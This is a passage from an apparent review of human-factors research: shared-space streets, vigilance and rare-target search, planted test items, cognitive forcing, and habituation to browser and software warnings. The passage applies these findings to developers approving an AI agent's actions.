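Crash counts don't record how people crossed the square, but Moody and Melia filmed 281 pedestrian movements through it in early 2011. They divided the square into zones beforehand so that they couldn't draw the boundaries to suit what they saw. Of the people who had to cross the traffic on their route, 56% walked round the edge, and most used the informal crossings. When a pedestrian and a vehicle were about to get in each other's way, the pedestrian gave way first 72% of the time. In some of those cases the driver then stopped too, but in 52% of all conflicts the pedestrian waited until the traffic had gone. Even at the informal crossings, drivers gave way first in only 37% of conflicts. About one in six of the people who crossed the line of the traffic ran.

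Moody and Melia also interviewed every fifth person who came through during the day, 144 in all. Of the 124 who answered a question comparing the old and new layouts, 80% had felt safer in the old one. Women were more likely than men to feel anxious about sharing the space (91% compared with 58%). People who crossed the square every day were more likely to want changes than those who came less than once a week. This counts against the idea that the discomfort comes from unfamiliarity, though daily users may also have more to gain from a better crossing.

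There was no film of the old layout, so these figures can't show that pedestrians gave way more often than they used to. The old layout was a fast one-way road with guard rails, where pedestrians presumably gave way nearly all the time, except when a light stopped the cars. The film does show that the new layout fell well short of its aim of having pedestrians and drivers share the space on roughly equal terms.

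An official study had been far more favourable. Consultants working for the British transport ministry recorded that 100% of pedestrians in the same square followed their "desire lines", the routes they would naturally choose. Moody and Melia point out that the consultants watched just 30 people and drew the desire lines after seeing where people walked. A pedestrian who detoured to avoid a lorry could therefore count as following their desire line.

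The same consultants compared ten British sites and found that streets with more shared-space features had slower traffic. They treated the features as the cause. But engineers may have been more willing to remove kerbs where traffic was already slow, and the analysis left out bends and narrower lanes, which slow drivers even without shared-space features.

Heavy traffic may explain much of the square's trouble. Edquist and Corben describe British research on streets that pedestrians share with buses. People there stopped walking in the middle once traffic passed about 200 vehicles an hour where most vehicles kept below 20 mph, or 50 an hour where most kept below 30 mph. Ashford's square had between 723 and 863 vehicles an hour during the day. When pedestrians on the streets shared with buses withdrew to the edges, the researchers saw fewer potential conflicts with vehicles but more collisions,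 presumably because the remaining conflicts were more dangerous.

The best-known London example is Exhibition Road, which runs between the museums of South Kensington. It was a conventional dual carriageway until the council laid a single patterned surface across it and set a 20 mph limit. Ioannis Kaparias and colleagues compared video from before and after the change, grading each conflict between a pedestrian and a vehicle by severity. They reported in 2013 that conflicts generally became less common. This is better evidence than Ashford's in one respect, because it includes data from before the change. But conflicts can fall because drivers take more care, because pedestrians do, or because the two keep apart, and the bus-street research suggests that keeping apart isn't always safe.

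Hammond and Musselwhite (2012), in *The attitudes, perceptions and concerns of pedestrians and vulnerable road users*, deliberately picked a street where shared space should do well. Widemarsh Street in Hereford, which Ben Hamilton-Baillie helped to design, has between 14,000 and 21,000 pedestrians a day and bars most vehicles from mid-morning until half past four. Hammond and Musselwhite studied it only when cars could use it. They collected 100 questionnaires from passers-by and walked the street with 13 people who were elderly or had mobility or sight problems. People were very positive about the scheme, particularly its looks, but were concerned about the kerbs and about vehicles entering the street.

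Judging by Hereford and Ashford, pedestrians seem to like shared space when there are many of them and few cars. The official consultants found a similar pattern at their ten sites, where drivers gave way more often when there were more pedestrians and less often when there was more traffic. Drivers can easily see a crowd and have little choice but to slow down for it, even if they are certain of the rules.

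### Pedestrians who could not take part

People have to negotiate with each other in shared space, and some are unable to. A blind person cannot see whether a driver is slowing down. Many blind people also use the kerb to tell where the pavement ends, so a level surface removes the cue that keeps them out of traffic. Deaf people may not hear a car or bicycle behind them, and a driver can't tell that they are deaf. Edquist and Corben add that children rely on rules for crossing the road until they are about ten, and are poor judges of speed and distance. Older people find it harder to judge gaps in traffic, and a fall does them more harm.

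Some features help one group but hinder another. The official consultants found that blind and partially sighted people wanted raised kerbs, while people with other disabilities preferred a flat surface. In Hereford, home to the Royal National College for the Blind, the designers compromised with a kerb 40 to 50 millimetres high in a contrasting colour. Tests at University College London had shown that blind and partially sighted people could not reliably detect kerbs lower than about 60 millimetres.

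People who find a street frightening can also avoid it, which makes its crash record look better. One of the people Moody and Melia interviewed had avoided the Ashford square "for a long time". A parent no longer let a child cross it alone on the way to school. Hammond and Musselwhite suggest that some of the reported reductions in crashes may come from vulnerable people using other streets. Few of the evaluations counted pedestrians before and after, and hardly any could have shown that elderly and blind people had stopped using a street if the total number of pedestrians stayed the same.

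These complaints eventually changed British policy. In 2015, Chris Holmes, a blind member of the House of Lords, published a survey in which 63% of respondents rated their experience of shared space as poor and 35% said they actively avoided it. People with bad experiences were probably more likely to respond, but even a fraction of that 35% would be troubling. A parliamentary committee called for a halt to new schemes in 2017. In January 2018, the Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation, the professional body for British highway engineers, published a review called *Creating Better Streets*. It recommended dropping the term "shared space" because people used it for streets that had little in common.

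That July, the government asked English councils to pause new level-surface schemes and withdrew its 2011 guidance. It later explained that the pause applied to busy places such as high streets, not to quiet residential roads. The government acted mainly because disabled people could not use the streets, not because crashes had risen, so the reversal is weak evidence about whether drivers were alert. It does show that a design that depends on everybody's attention can exclude people who cannot give it.

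### Whether ambiguity made drivers alert

These studies recorded speeds, delays, conflicts, crashes and opinions, but none measured drivers' attention. That would have required recording where drivers looked, how quickly they reacted, or whether they noticed something unexpected. Slow driving doesn't by itself show that drivers were alert, because a bored driver will also go slowly round a tight roundabout behind a bus.

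Pedestrians and cyclists clearly did become more watchful. They waited, ran, detoured and complained of feeling unsafe. Broer noticed that nearly every cyclist at the Laweiplein signalled before turning, since it was in their own interest that drivers notice them. Monderman had welcomed such unease, but Rob Methorst, a road-safety expert at the Dutch transport ministry, told Broer that seeing it as a good sign was plain nonsense. Letty Aarts of SWOV thought that unease could make people more alert, but that this helped only at low speeds, because at higher speeds they would react too late.

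A street may also be too ambiguous. Hammond and Musselwhite mention the Yerkes–Dodson law, an old rule of thumb in psychology that people perform best at a moderate level of arousal, and that the best level is lower for complex tasks. By that rule, some uncertainty could help on a dull road, but a crowded junction already has plenty. This would fit the contrast between Haren and the junction at De Drift, where cyclists froze or fled to the zebra crossing. But the two places differ in too many other ways to conclude that the law explains the contrast.

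Three short trials described by Edquist and Corben came closer to removing only the cues. In each, a British council switched off the traffic lights at a junction without rebuilding it. Queues shrank and people crossed somewhat faster, but many pedestrians felt unsafe. At the site with more pedestrians, 75% wanted the lights back. The trials were too short to show much about crashes or how drivers would behave once they got used to the change.

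In Australia's signposted "shared zones", drivers must legally give way to pedestrians. An observer cited by Edquist and Corben found that where such a zone looked like an ordinary street, pedestrians gave way to cars despite the signs. Where it had paving, narrow lanes and café tables close to the traffic, most drivers gave way. Advocates of shared space could fairly cite this as support for making streets look different, but not for making them ambiguous, because café tables make it plain to drivers that people are about to walk in front of the car.

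It is also unclear whether any effect lasts. Broer thought the Laweiplein's unusual appearance required some extra attention, but expected regular visitors to get used to it. Moody and Melia likewise asked whether drivers' unease would fade if shared space became common, and called for longer monitoring. Haratbar, however, hoped that speeds in Ashford would fall further as drivers became familiar with the scheme. That would make sense if drivers were learning a new rule, but not if uncertainty was slowing them down. In the meantime, the council installed an electronic sign showing drivers their speed.

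Narrow lanes, low speeds, roundabouts and visible crowds probably make streets safer, but there is very little evidence that confusion does. This is another reason not to make an AI agent's requests deliberately unclear.

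## Laboratory experiments on watching, waiting and forced thinking

The street studies did not measure attention directly. In a laboratory, experimenters can measure it by hiding a target and counting how often a person finds it. They can also change one factor at a time, such as how rare the target is, how long the person must wait, or whether the person must answer before seeing a machine's suggestion.

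### Watching for a rare event

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss them. The Cambridge psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test, which he described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Watchers sat for two hours in front of a blank dial whose pointer moved one step every second. Twelve times in each half hour, the pointer jumped two steps, and the watcher had to press a key.

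The watchers missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second, and 27 to 28% after that, so most of the decline came early. Mackworth also found that people kept up their performance if they rested every other half hour or if somebody told them each time whether they had caught the jump.

*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports that later studies often find a decline in performance after 15 to 20 minutes. European rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, probably because of this research. To test the limit, Buser and colleagues had 71 professional screeners inspect images for an hour, some with a ten-minute break every 20 minutes and others with no breaks. Neither group got worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones, though the screeners without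 breaks reported more distress. In a four-month trial at a real airport, screeners' detection fell over the hour only when they inspected many images per minute.

The difference probably lies in the task. A person who looks away from Mackworth's clock for a second misses the signal, whereas a bag, like a confirmation prompt, stays on the screen until somebody decides about it. But the laboratory screeners had an easier job than real ones in one respect, because at least one bag in eight contained a threat.

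### Why searchers miss rare targets

People miss targets more often when they are rare, even when the target stays in view. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered images. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe describes a version with X-rayed bags, in which people missed about 20% of the guns and knives when half of the bags held a weapon, and 40% when only one bag in fifty did.

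Experts also miss more when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues added 100 breast scans, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of a Boston hospital at one or two a week. The radiologists knew about the experiment but not which scans belonged to it. WBUR (2011) reported that they missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, but only 12% when they read the same scans in one sitting. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, since a radiologist in a busy clinic also has other things to think about.

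Dangerous requests to an AI agent may be rarer than any of these targets. The nearest evidence is from a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, those requests would fall in the second group.

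A searcher can miss more targets by becoming worse at telling them from everything else or by becoming more reluctant to report them. Psychologists call the first a fall in sensitivity and the second a shift in criterion. Sensitivity is z(H) − z(F) and the criterion is −½[z(H) + z(F)], where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve.

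Suppose we could score how dangerous each request seems to the developer. Harmless requests score 0 on average and dangerous ones score 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer refuses any request that scores above a threshold. The table shows the results for 10,000 requests, ten of which are dangerous.

| Developer | Dangerous requests caught | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
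| Reluctant, with a threshold of 2 | 5 | about 227 |
| More willing, with a threshold of 1 | about 8 | about 1,585 |
| Reluctant but more discerning, so that dangerous requests average 3 | about 8 | about 227 |

Either change catches about three more dangerous requests, but greater willingness to flag requests also adds over 1,300 false alarms. A designer who counts only the catches cannot tell which change occurred.

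Rarity mostly affects searchers' willingness to report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers' criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there", a very large effect. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell whether a target was present, hardly changed. The true shift is probably smaller, because smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts. Fewer than half of the eligible comparisons came with usable data.

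The shift was larger when people were told after every answer whether they had been right. This seems to conflict with Mackworth's finding that watchers did better with feedback, but when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn how rare the targets are. A developer whose agent carries on smoothly after every approval may likewise be learning that problems are rare.

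Warnings do little to stop people from missing rare targets. In Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), 20 people searched for tools among pictures of toys, birds and other objects. The experimenters warned them that tools would be rare and told them not to answer "absent" automatically. People who could not change their answers still missed 31% of the tools when only 2% of the pictures contained one.

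The other ten people could press a key to correct their previous answer. Corrections cut the share of rare tools they missed from 27% to 10%, or from roughly 54 misses to 20 out of about 200 rare tools. They had evidently seen many of the tools they first missed but pressed the wrong key out of habit. An agent could give a developer the same chance to correct a mistake by pausing for a few seconds after an approval and showing an undo button.

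The benefit may be limited to quick, easy searches. People in this experiment took less than three seconds per picture on average. Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe tried a correction key with harder images in *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed* (2009), and people still often missed some types of rare targets. A developer can take back a hasty click only after noticing something wrong with the command.

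Inattention also causes people to miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of these misses to mind wandering. This is compatible with a shift in criterion, because a person whose mind has wandered presumably falls back on the usual answer.

### Planted test items

If people miss threats because threats are rare, one remedy is to add fake ones. Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. According to Buser, airports do this to about 1 to 4% of bags. The screener learns at once that the threat was fake, and the airport records who missed it.

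Wolfe and colleagues tested the principle in 2007, in seven experiments on ways to reduce misses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one method worked, which was to interrupt the ordinary images with a burst in which targets were common and people received feedback. This also raised false alarms, as expected from a change in willingness (see the table above). New airport screeners likewise found more weapons during a burst, and Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the improvement lasted when weapons became rare again.

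The most detailed recent test is more favourable to planting. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T among Ls. One display in ten contained a T. In some blocks the experimenters scattered 50 extra displays with a T among the 250 ordinary ones, and circled the T after each answer. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms.

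Later experiments in the series showed why planting helped. When students had to look for either a T or an O, planting only Ts did not improve their detection of Os. In an eye-tracking experiment, planting raised detection from 68% to 76%. The students looked first at letters that resembled the targets planted most often, but they did not inspect more letters overall. Planting also helped when the experimenters gave no feedback, apparently because it made targets seem more common.

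False alarms were so rare in these experiments that Becker and colleagues could not calculate sensitivity. In the last experiment, detection rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. If the false-alarm rate began at 1%, a greater willingness to report targets could alone produce that gain while raising false alarms to only about 1.5%, a change that would be easy to miss. The eye movements are better evidence that planting did more than increase this willingness, since the students were less likely to overlook a target altogether. But they gained only a habit of looking for particular shapes, and they still missed about a quarter of the targets.

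Planting fakes can raise detection, but much of the gain in earlier work came from people being more willing to raise an alarm, and the improvement in searching seems narrow. A developer who had seen many fake requests to delete a database might get quicker at spotting the word "destroy" but no better at noticing a leaked password. Planting at the rate used with the students would also add twelve fake requests to the developer's sixty.

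Evidence from real workplaces is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted threat image projection compared with those that had not, but the performance data are secret. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into a screening task did not improve sensitivity beyond what a second reader achieved. A second reader costs more than test cases, but an AI agent's automatic reviewer is a cheap version of one.

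Planted threats also have to be convincing. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images from their own airport. About a third looked unrealistic, either because the threat seemed to pass through another object or because no terrorist would have put it there. This was true of 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. Screeners at that airport caught 88% of planted threats, but they may have caught some by noticing that the image looked fake.

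Even so, planted items are useful for measuring people's performance. Buser compared screeners' results on planted images with their results in covert tests, in which somebody tries to carry a real weapon through the checkpoint, and concluded that the planted images can be a valid measure. But an airport needs to show each screener about 100 of them before the score is reasonably reliable.

### Waiting and mere difficulty

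Slowing people down has helped less than one might expect. Forcing slower answers was among the six remedies that failed in Wolfe's 2007 series. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that people may have put off starting their search, or spent the extra time judging when they could safely answer. A developer facing an approve button that stays grey for ten seconds could do either. However, Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment in which an enforced delay reduced the shift in criterion.

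The question people have to answer may matter more. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Taylor and colleagues that replaced "Is there a target?" with "Which item looks most like the target?" The effect of rarity disappeared. Screeners who answered only that question would send every bag for inspection, so other researchers added a second step in which people said whether the chosen item was a target. The effect then returned. Asking a developer to pick out the riskiest part of a script might therefore get them to look at the right line without getting them to refuse it.

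*Overcoming Intuition* (2007), by Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues, comes closer than these experiments to testing whether difficulty by itself makes people think. The researchers gave 40 students three short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Half of the students read the puzzles in clear black type, and 90% of them made at least one mistake. Among the other half, who read the puzzles in small, pale grey italics, 35% did.

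The pale type only made the same words harder to read, without giving the students information, extra instructions or a reason to care more about the answer. If it improved their reasoning, designers could make people more careful just by making an interface awkward. The experiment is therefore the closest laboratory equivalent of an approve button that the developer must hold down. The puzzles are also a fair match for habitual approval, because in both cases the person has to stop and question an answer that comes easily.

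The result did not hold up when Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues combined the original data with 16 attempts to repeat the experiment, covering more than 7,000 people, in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015). Hard-to-read type had no effect on how many puzzles people solved. The researchers also found no benefit when they looked at people of different ability and at different settings. People did take slightly longer to answer, so a designer who measured only how long people took might have thought the type was working.

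This removes the best-known evidence that difficulty has a general benefit, though it does not rule out every benefit. A designer who wants people to reason about a command has little reason to expect that a harder interface will make them do so.

### Thinking before accepting the answer

Cognitive forcing adds a specific mental step. The method comes from medicine and aviation. The examples in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) are checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a rule that doctors must consider another explanation before settling on a diagnosis.

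The starting point for using forced thinking with AI is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which reports an online experiment with 199 people. They looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient richest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. Some worked alone. Others saw a simulated AI's suggestion with an explanation or a statement of how confident it was. The rest used one of three designs meant to force them to think. One showed the suggestion only if the person asked for it. Another had people choose their own answer before seeing the suggestion, then let them change it. The third made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion.

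The researchers measured overreliance, which here means accepting the AI's suggestion when it was wrong. People did this less often with the forcing designs than with the explanations, and the difference was statistically significant. The main comparison pooled the three forcing designs, so it does not show whether waiting alone would have worked. The wait also differed from a delayed approve button because people could see the problem but not the answer, so they could use the time to work it out.

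Users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefits also went mainly to people with a high "need for cognition", a psychological measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use forcing on people who would rather not think about the request. Average results can also hide a group of users who find the design annoying and benefit little from it.

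A more recent paper, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, applies cognitive forcing to plans that an AI proposes before helping with a piece of writing, a task similar to approving an agent's plan. It warns that too much disruption can add to mental load, worsen performance or reduce trust. Chen and Gero cite research by Zhi and colleagues in which starting a task alone before getting AI help supported better critical thinking, provided that people had enough time, which a developer with a deadline may not have.

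Chen and Gero describe a study by Choi and colleagues that gives another reason to worry about showing the machine's answer first. AI suggestions more than doubled the speed at which experts labelled documents, but they also drew the experts' decisions towards the AI's, and the experts overlooked several rare but important concepts.

### Effort in the task and effort in the interface

Chen and Gero's own experiment is one of the few to compare several kinds of friction on the same people. Each of the 24 participants wrote eight short paragraphs, one with each of six friction designs, one with an ordinary chatbot and one alone. Afterwards they did 50 sums to clear their short-term memory, then wrote down what they remembered of each paragraph and tried to pick their own sentence from four options.

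People using the ordinary chatbot rated their sense of owning the text at 2 out of 5 on average. The table shows how much each design added to that rating and whether it produced a statistically significant gain on the two memory tests.

| Design | Rise in ownership | Better recall | Better recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot answers only with questions | 2.25 | Yes | Yes |
| The user must write at least 20 words and gets back about half as many | 1.92 | Yes | No |
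| The chatbot gives one sentence at a time | 1.38 | Yes | Yes |
| The reply shows for 15 seconds at a time | 1.21 | Yes | No |
| The user drafts an answer first | 1.04 | No | No |
| The user holds down four keys to see the reply | 1.00 | Yes | No |

On the recall test, people scored 0.38 out of 1 for text written with the ordinary chatbot and 0.88 for text they had written alone. When the chatbot asked them questions, they scored 0.40 higher than with the ordinary chatbot, nearly as high as when they worked alone. The recognition results are less precise because each person answered only one question per design. People gave about 15 correct answers out of 24 with the ordinary chatbot, 23 with the questions and 24 with single sentences.

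The weak result for drafting first is surprising because that design most resembles the one in which Buçinca's participants chose an answer before seeing the AI's. Chen and Gero suggest that people could still adopt the chatbot's finished prose after contributing an idea. A developer who types the name of a database and then sees a long, confident explanation from the agent could also stop thinking at that point. However, the two experiments measured different things, and a person may forget the wording of a paragraph they checked carefully.

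Writing a paragraph took longer, on average, with each of the six friction designs than with no AI at all. It took 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot and about twice as long with the 20-word minimum. Many of the designs also felt like more work than writing alone, so people may have little reason to keep using the chatbot.

Chen and Gero distinguish effort spent on the task from effort spent managing the interface, and the interviews and usage logs show both. When the chatbot replied with questions, people had to work out their own argument. When it gave one sentence at a time, many built up a paragraph by asking for a claim, then evidence, then an example. With the hidden replies, one participant was preoccupied with "how to deal with this sudden loss of info", and another could not scroll because the four keys took both hands.

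The distinction fits the interviews better than the memory scores, because recall also improved with both kinds of hidden reply. Some people found those replies so inconvenient that they wrote the text themselves, which would help them remember it. This kind of friction may therefore work by discouraging people from using the AI. That could be worthwhile for a student, but a developer who has an agent run a migration wants the agent to complete it.

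Questions might also help a participant who had not yet formed a view, but one who already had an argument and wanted supporting facts found them frustrating. Several people wanted to turn the friction on or off depending on what they were doing. Similarly, if an agent asks a developer which database a command will delete, the question could be useful the first time but pointless when the developer has just checked.

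Before the experiment, Chen and Gero also tried random capital letters, shaking text and symbols in place of some nouns. They dropped all three because the replies became too hard to understand and use. They made this design judgement without measuring the effects, but it agrees with the failure of hard-to-read type.

Some participants also found ways around the obstacles within the few minutes they spent using each design. One met the 20-word minimum by adding strings of repeated letters, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier answers back into the prompt.

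## Warnings and confirmation prompts in browsers and hospitals

Web browsers and hospital prescribing software have interrupted people with warnings for decades. The people who answer them are usually trying to do something else, and a wrong answer can infect a computer or harm a patient. These conditions are therefore more like the developer's than those in a laboratory experiment, although researchers often can't tell from the records which answers were wrong.

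### Browser warnings

When a browser detects a possible danger, it fills the window with a warning, and the user can either leave or click through to the page. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) counted how often people clicked through, using data on 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed to users who shared usage statistics in the spring and early summer of 2013.

Browsers show malware warnings for sites that may install harmful software, and phishing warnings for sites that imitate others to steal passwords. They show certificate warnings when they cannot confirm a site's identity.

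| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Many security specialists had believed that people ignore nearly all warnings, largely because most people in laboratory studies clicked through them. In one of those studies, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

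People mostly heeded the warnings that were nearly always right. Both browsers based their malware and phishing warnings on a list with almost no false alarms. Certificate warnings often result from a badly configured server, which the browser usually can't tell from an attack, so a person who clicks through is often making a sensible choice. Akhawe and Felt also found that the clickthrough rate for Chrome's malware warning varied from 11.2% to 24.9% between weeks. They suggest that people disbelieved the warning when a well-known site had accidentally loaded an advertisement from a dangerous source.

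A smaller share of users got past certificate warnings in Firefox, which required three clicks, than in Chrome, which required one. The extra clicks may not be the reason, since Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to Firefox's one, and a larger share of users still got past them. Of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks on a certificate warning, 84% also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, and that another click then makes little difference.

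Firefox also remembered its users' decisions. Suppose somebody turns back from one site with a faulty certificate but visits another such site nine times. Firefox would warn them twice and record a click-through rate of 50%, while Chrome would warn them ten times and record 90%. Chrome also blocked some important sites when their certificates failed, which removed warnings that people would probably have heeded. This blocking could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers.

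Chrome users also showed signs of habituation. The most common certificate error accounted for 56% of Chrome's certificate warnings. People clicked through 82% of these warnings, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates accounted for another 18% of warnings. People clicked through 57% of these, about half the time within 2.7 seconds. Repetition may have made people careless, or they may have learned that the most common error was usually harmless.

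Few users looked for more information about certificate warnings. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of them, and no Firefox user in the sample opened "Technical Details". Chrome described the specific error in the warning's main text, and users' decisions varied with the type of error. Firefox didn't describe the error until a later box, where users' decisions varied little with its type.

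### Boxes that look familiar

People also carry habits over from one kind of prompt to another. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell tested different versions of a consent request on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording, and buttons that made clear the decision was voluntary, reduced the share who agreed. The more the request resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it, presumably because they were used to clicking through such agreements.

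*The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments, two in the field and one with brain imaging. People who had become used to ordinary notifications also responded less to security warnings. This could happen even when they knew the difference. Making the warnings look different, or require a different response, reduced the effect. If an agent uses the same confirmation box for listing a folder and deleting a database, its user may therefore get used to the box and approve the deletion without paying attention.

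Small changes in layout can shift what people agree to. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) describes three experiments on cookie notices with 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. More people accepted tracking when they had a yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category separately. Highlighting or preselecting an option also had a large effect. In a separate field experiment with 40 people, moving the refuse button off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

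An extra click can deter people, at least when they care little about the choice. People will click three times to reach a web page they want to read, but may not click twice to refuse a cookie. A developer who wants the agent to finish is more like someone trying to reach a web page, so extra clicks on the approve button may achieve little.

### The same warning for weeks

Most studies of habituation to warnings fit dozens of exposures into one session. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed people for longer. They first scanned the brains and tracked the eyes of 15 people for half an hour on each of five days. The participants saw 260 images a day, many of them security warnings. Some warnings always looked the same, while others changed colour, gained a symbol, or moved.

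Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as the warnings repeated, and people looked at fewer points on each warning, an average of 9.1 on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline. Attention fell more slowly for the warnings that changed, though it did not recover more overnight.

A second experiment tested whether fewer glances lead to worse decisions. Each weekday for three weeks, 102 students used their own phones to download and rank three apps from a store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each download, they saw a list of the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told them to refuse any app that requested one of four permissions, such as the right to delete their photos, and had tested them on those four. They had also warned that students who reviewed too many such apps might lose their course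 credit.

At first, both groups refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students who always saw the same warning design refused 55%, and those whose warning kept changing refused 76%. The researchers replaced the set of designs every four days to keep it fresh, which favored the changing warnings.

In their statistical model, leaving aside recovery between days, each further warning multiplied the odds of refusing a risky app by about 0.973 if the warning stayed the same and by about 0.988 if it changed. The odds therefore halved after about 26 identical warnings or 58 changing ones. Students saw about five warnings a day, so this would take them about 5 days with identical warnings and 12 with changing ones. If the same rates applied to a developer who answers sixty prompts a day, the odds would halve within a day even if the prompts changed.

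More than a third of the warnings in this experiment were risky, a far higher share than an agent's user is likely to face. The students stopped heeding them anyway, perhaps because nothing bad happened when they accepted one. Even frequent risks may not keep people careful if they never see the harm.

### Making people handle the decisive words

Another approach is to make people look at, or physically act on, the part of the prompt that matters. For *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues hired people online to review games. One game seemed to need new software, and 2,277 people reached an imitation Windows box that asked them to approve the installation. Some saw "Microsoft Corporation" as the publisher, and others saw "Miicr0s0ft Corporation". The table shows five of the twelve versions.

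| Design | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Installed from Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Plain box | 61% | 63% |
| A second box asking people to check the publisher | 55% | 68% |
| Publisher's name in yellow on black | 39% | 65% |
| A moving highlight and a five-second wait | 31% | 60% |
| The person must retype the publisher's name | 32% | 60% |

With the plain box, the false name made almost no difference. The last two designs halved the risky installations and hardly affected the safe ones. People's sensitivity, the measure used for rare targets, rose from about 0.07 to 0.7, so they became better at telling risky installations from safe ones as well as more willing to refuse.

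But people who noticed a problem did not always act on it. Of the 31 people who retyped the false name and still installed the software, 23 could later pick that name out of a list. In pilot tests, people who had spotted the error often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. A developer who types the name of the live database could likewise approve its deletion, believing that a backup exists.

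Doubling the wait from five seconds to ten was not better in a second experiment, in which a game asked for access to the user's files. It cut approval of the dangerous request from 27% to 19%, but it also cut approval of a harmless one from 36% to 24%. The groups had fewer than 40 people each, so these figures are rough.

In the third experiment, 872 people repeatedly clicked "yes" on the same box, in most versions for two and a half minutes. Then a line of text in the box changed to an instruction to press "no" and finish early. Only 14% of those with the plain box obeyed the first time the instruction appeared, and 61% never did. Yellow highlighting, which had worked well on people who saw it once, did no better than the plain box. When the design made people wait, swipe across the text or retype it before they could continue, between 44% and 74% obeyed the first time.

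Those results compare designs after heavy repetition, but don't show how much less effective repetition had made each one. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested this in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014) by varying the number of repetitions. More repetitions cut the share of people who noticed the change in a plain box to about a third. Repetition made no difference for the two designs that made people interact with the text, by swiping or retyping.

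*Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) then repeated the test for the plain box and the swipe. The table gives the share of people who followed the new instruction at once.

| Boxes seen before the change | Plain, 2014 | Swipe, 2014 | Plain, 2019 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 58% | 28% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 58% | 22% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 55% | 15% | 37% |

The swipe worked better than the plain box both times, but in 2019 its effect faded with repetition, from 55% to 37%. A drop that large would occur less than 2% of the time if repetition made no difference. People also got faster at swiping. The median time on the last box before the change was 32 seconds for those who had seen only one box and under five seconds for those who had seen twenty.

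Busse and colleagues also ran a version with 1,236 people in which mistakes seemed to cost money. Accepting a properly signed message earned some participants a few cents, and accepting an unsigned one wiped out all their earnings. The prospect of losing money cut the share of wrong answers by 12 to 14 percentage points. Seeing twenty practice boxes instead of one raised the share of wrong answers by 16 points with the plain box, but by only about one point with the swipe. Practice therefore weakened the swipe less in this version than in the straight repeat, though the two versions measured different things.

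These gains lasted through twenty repetitions within a few minutes. None of the experiments tested whether a swipe still directs people's attention after six months of daily use, when the movement may have become as automatic as a click.

### Overridden drug alerts

Hospital software checks each new prescription against the patient's records and shows an alert if it finds a conflict. Clinicians override most of these alerts. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, found override rates from 49% to 96%.

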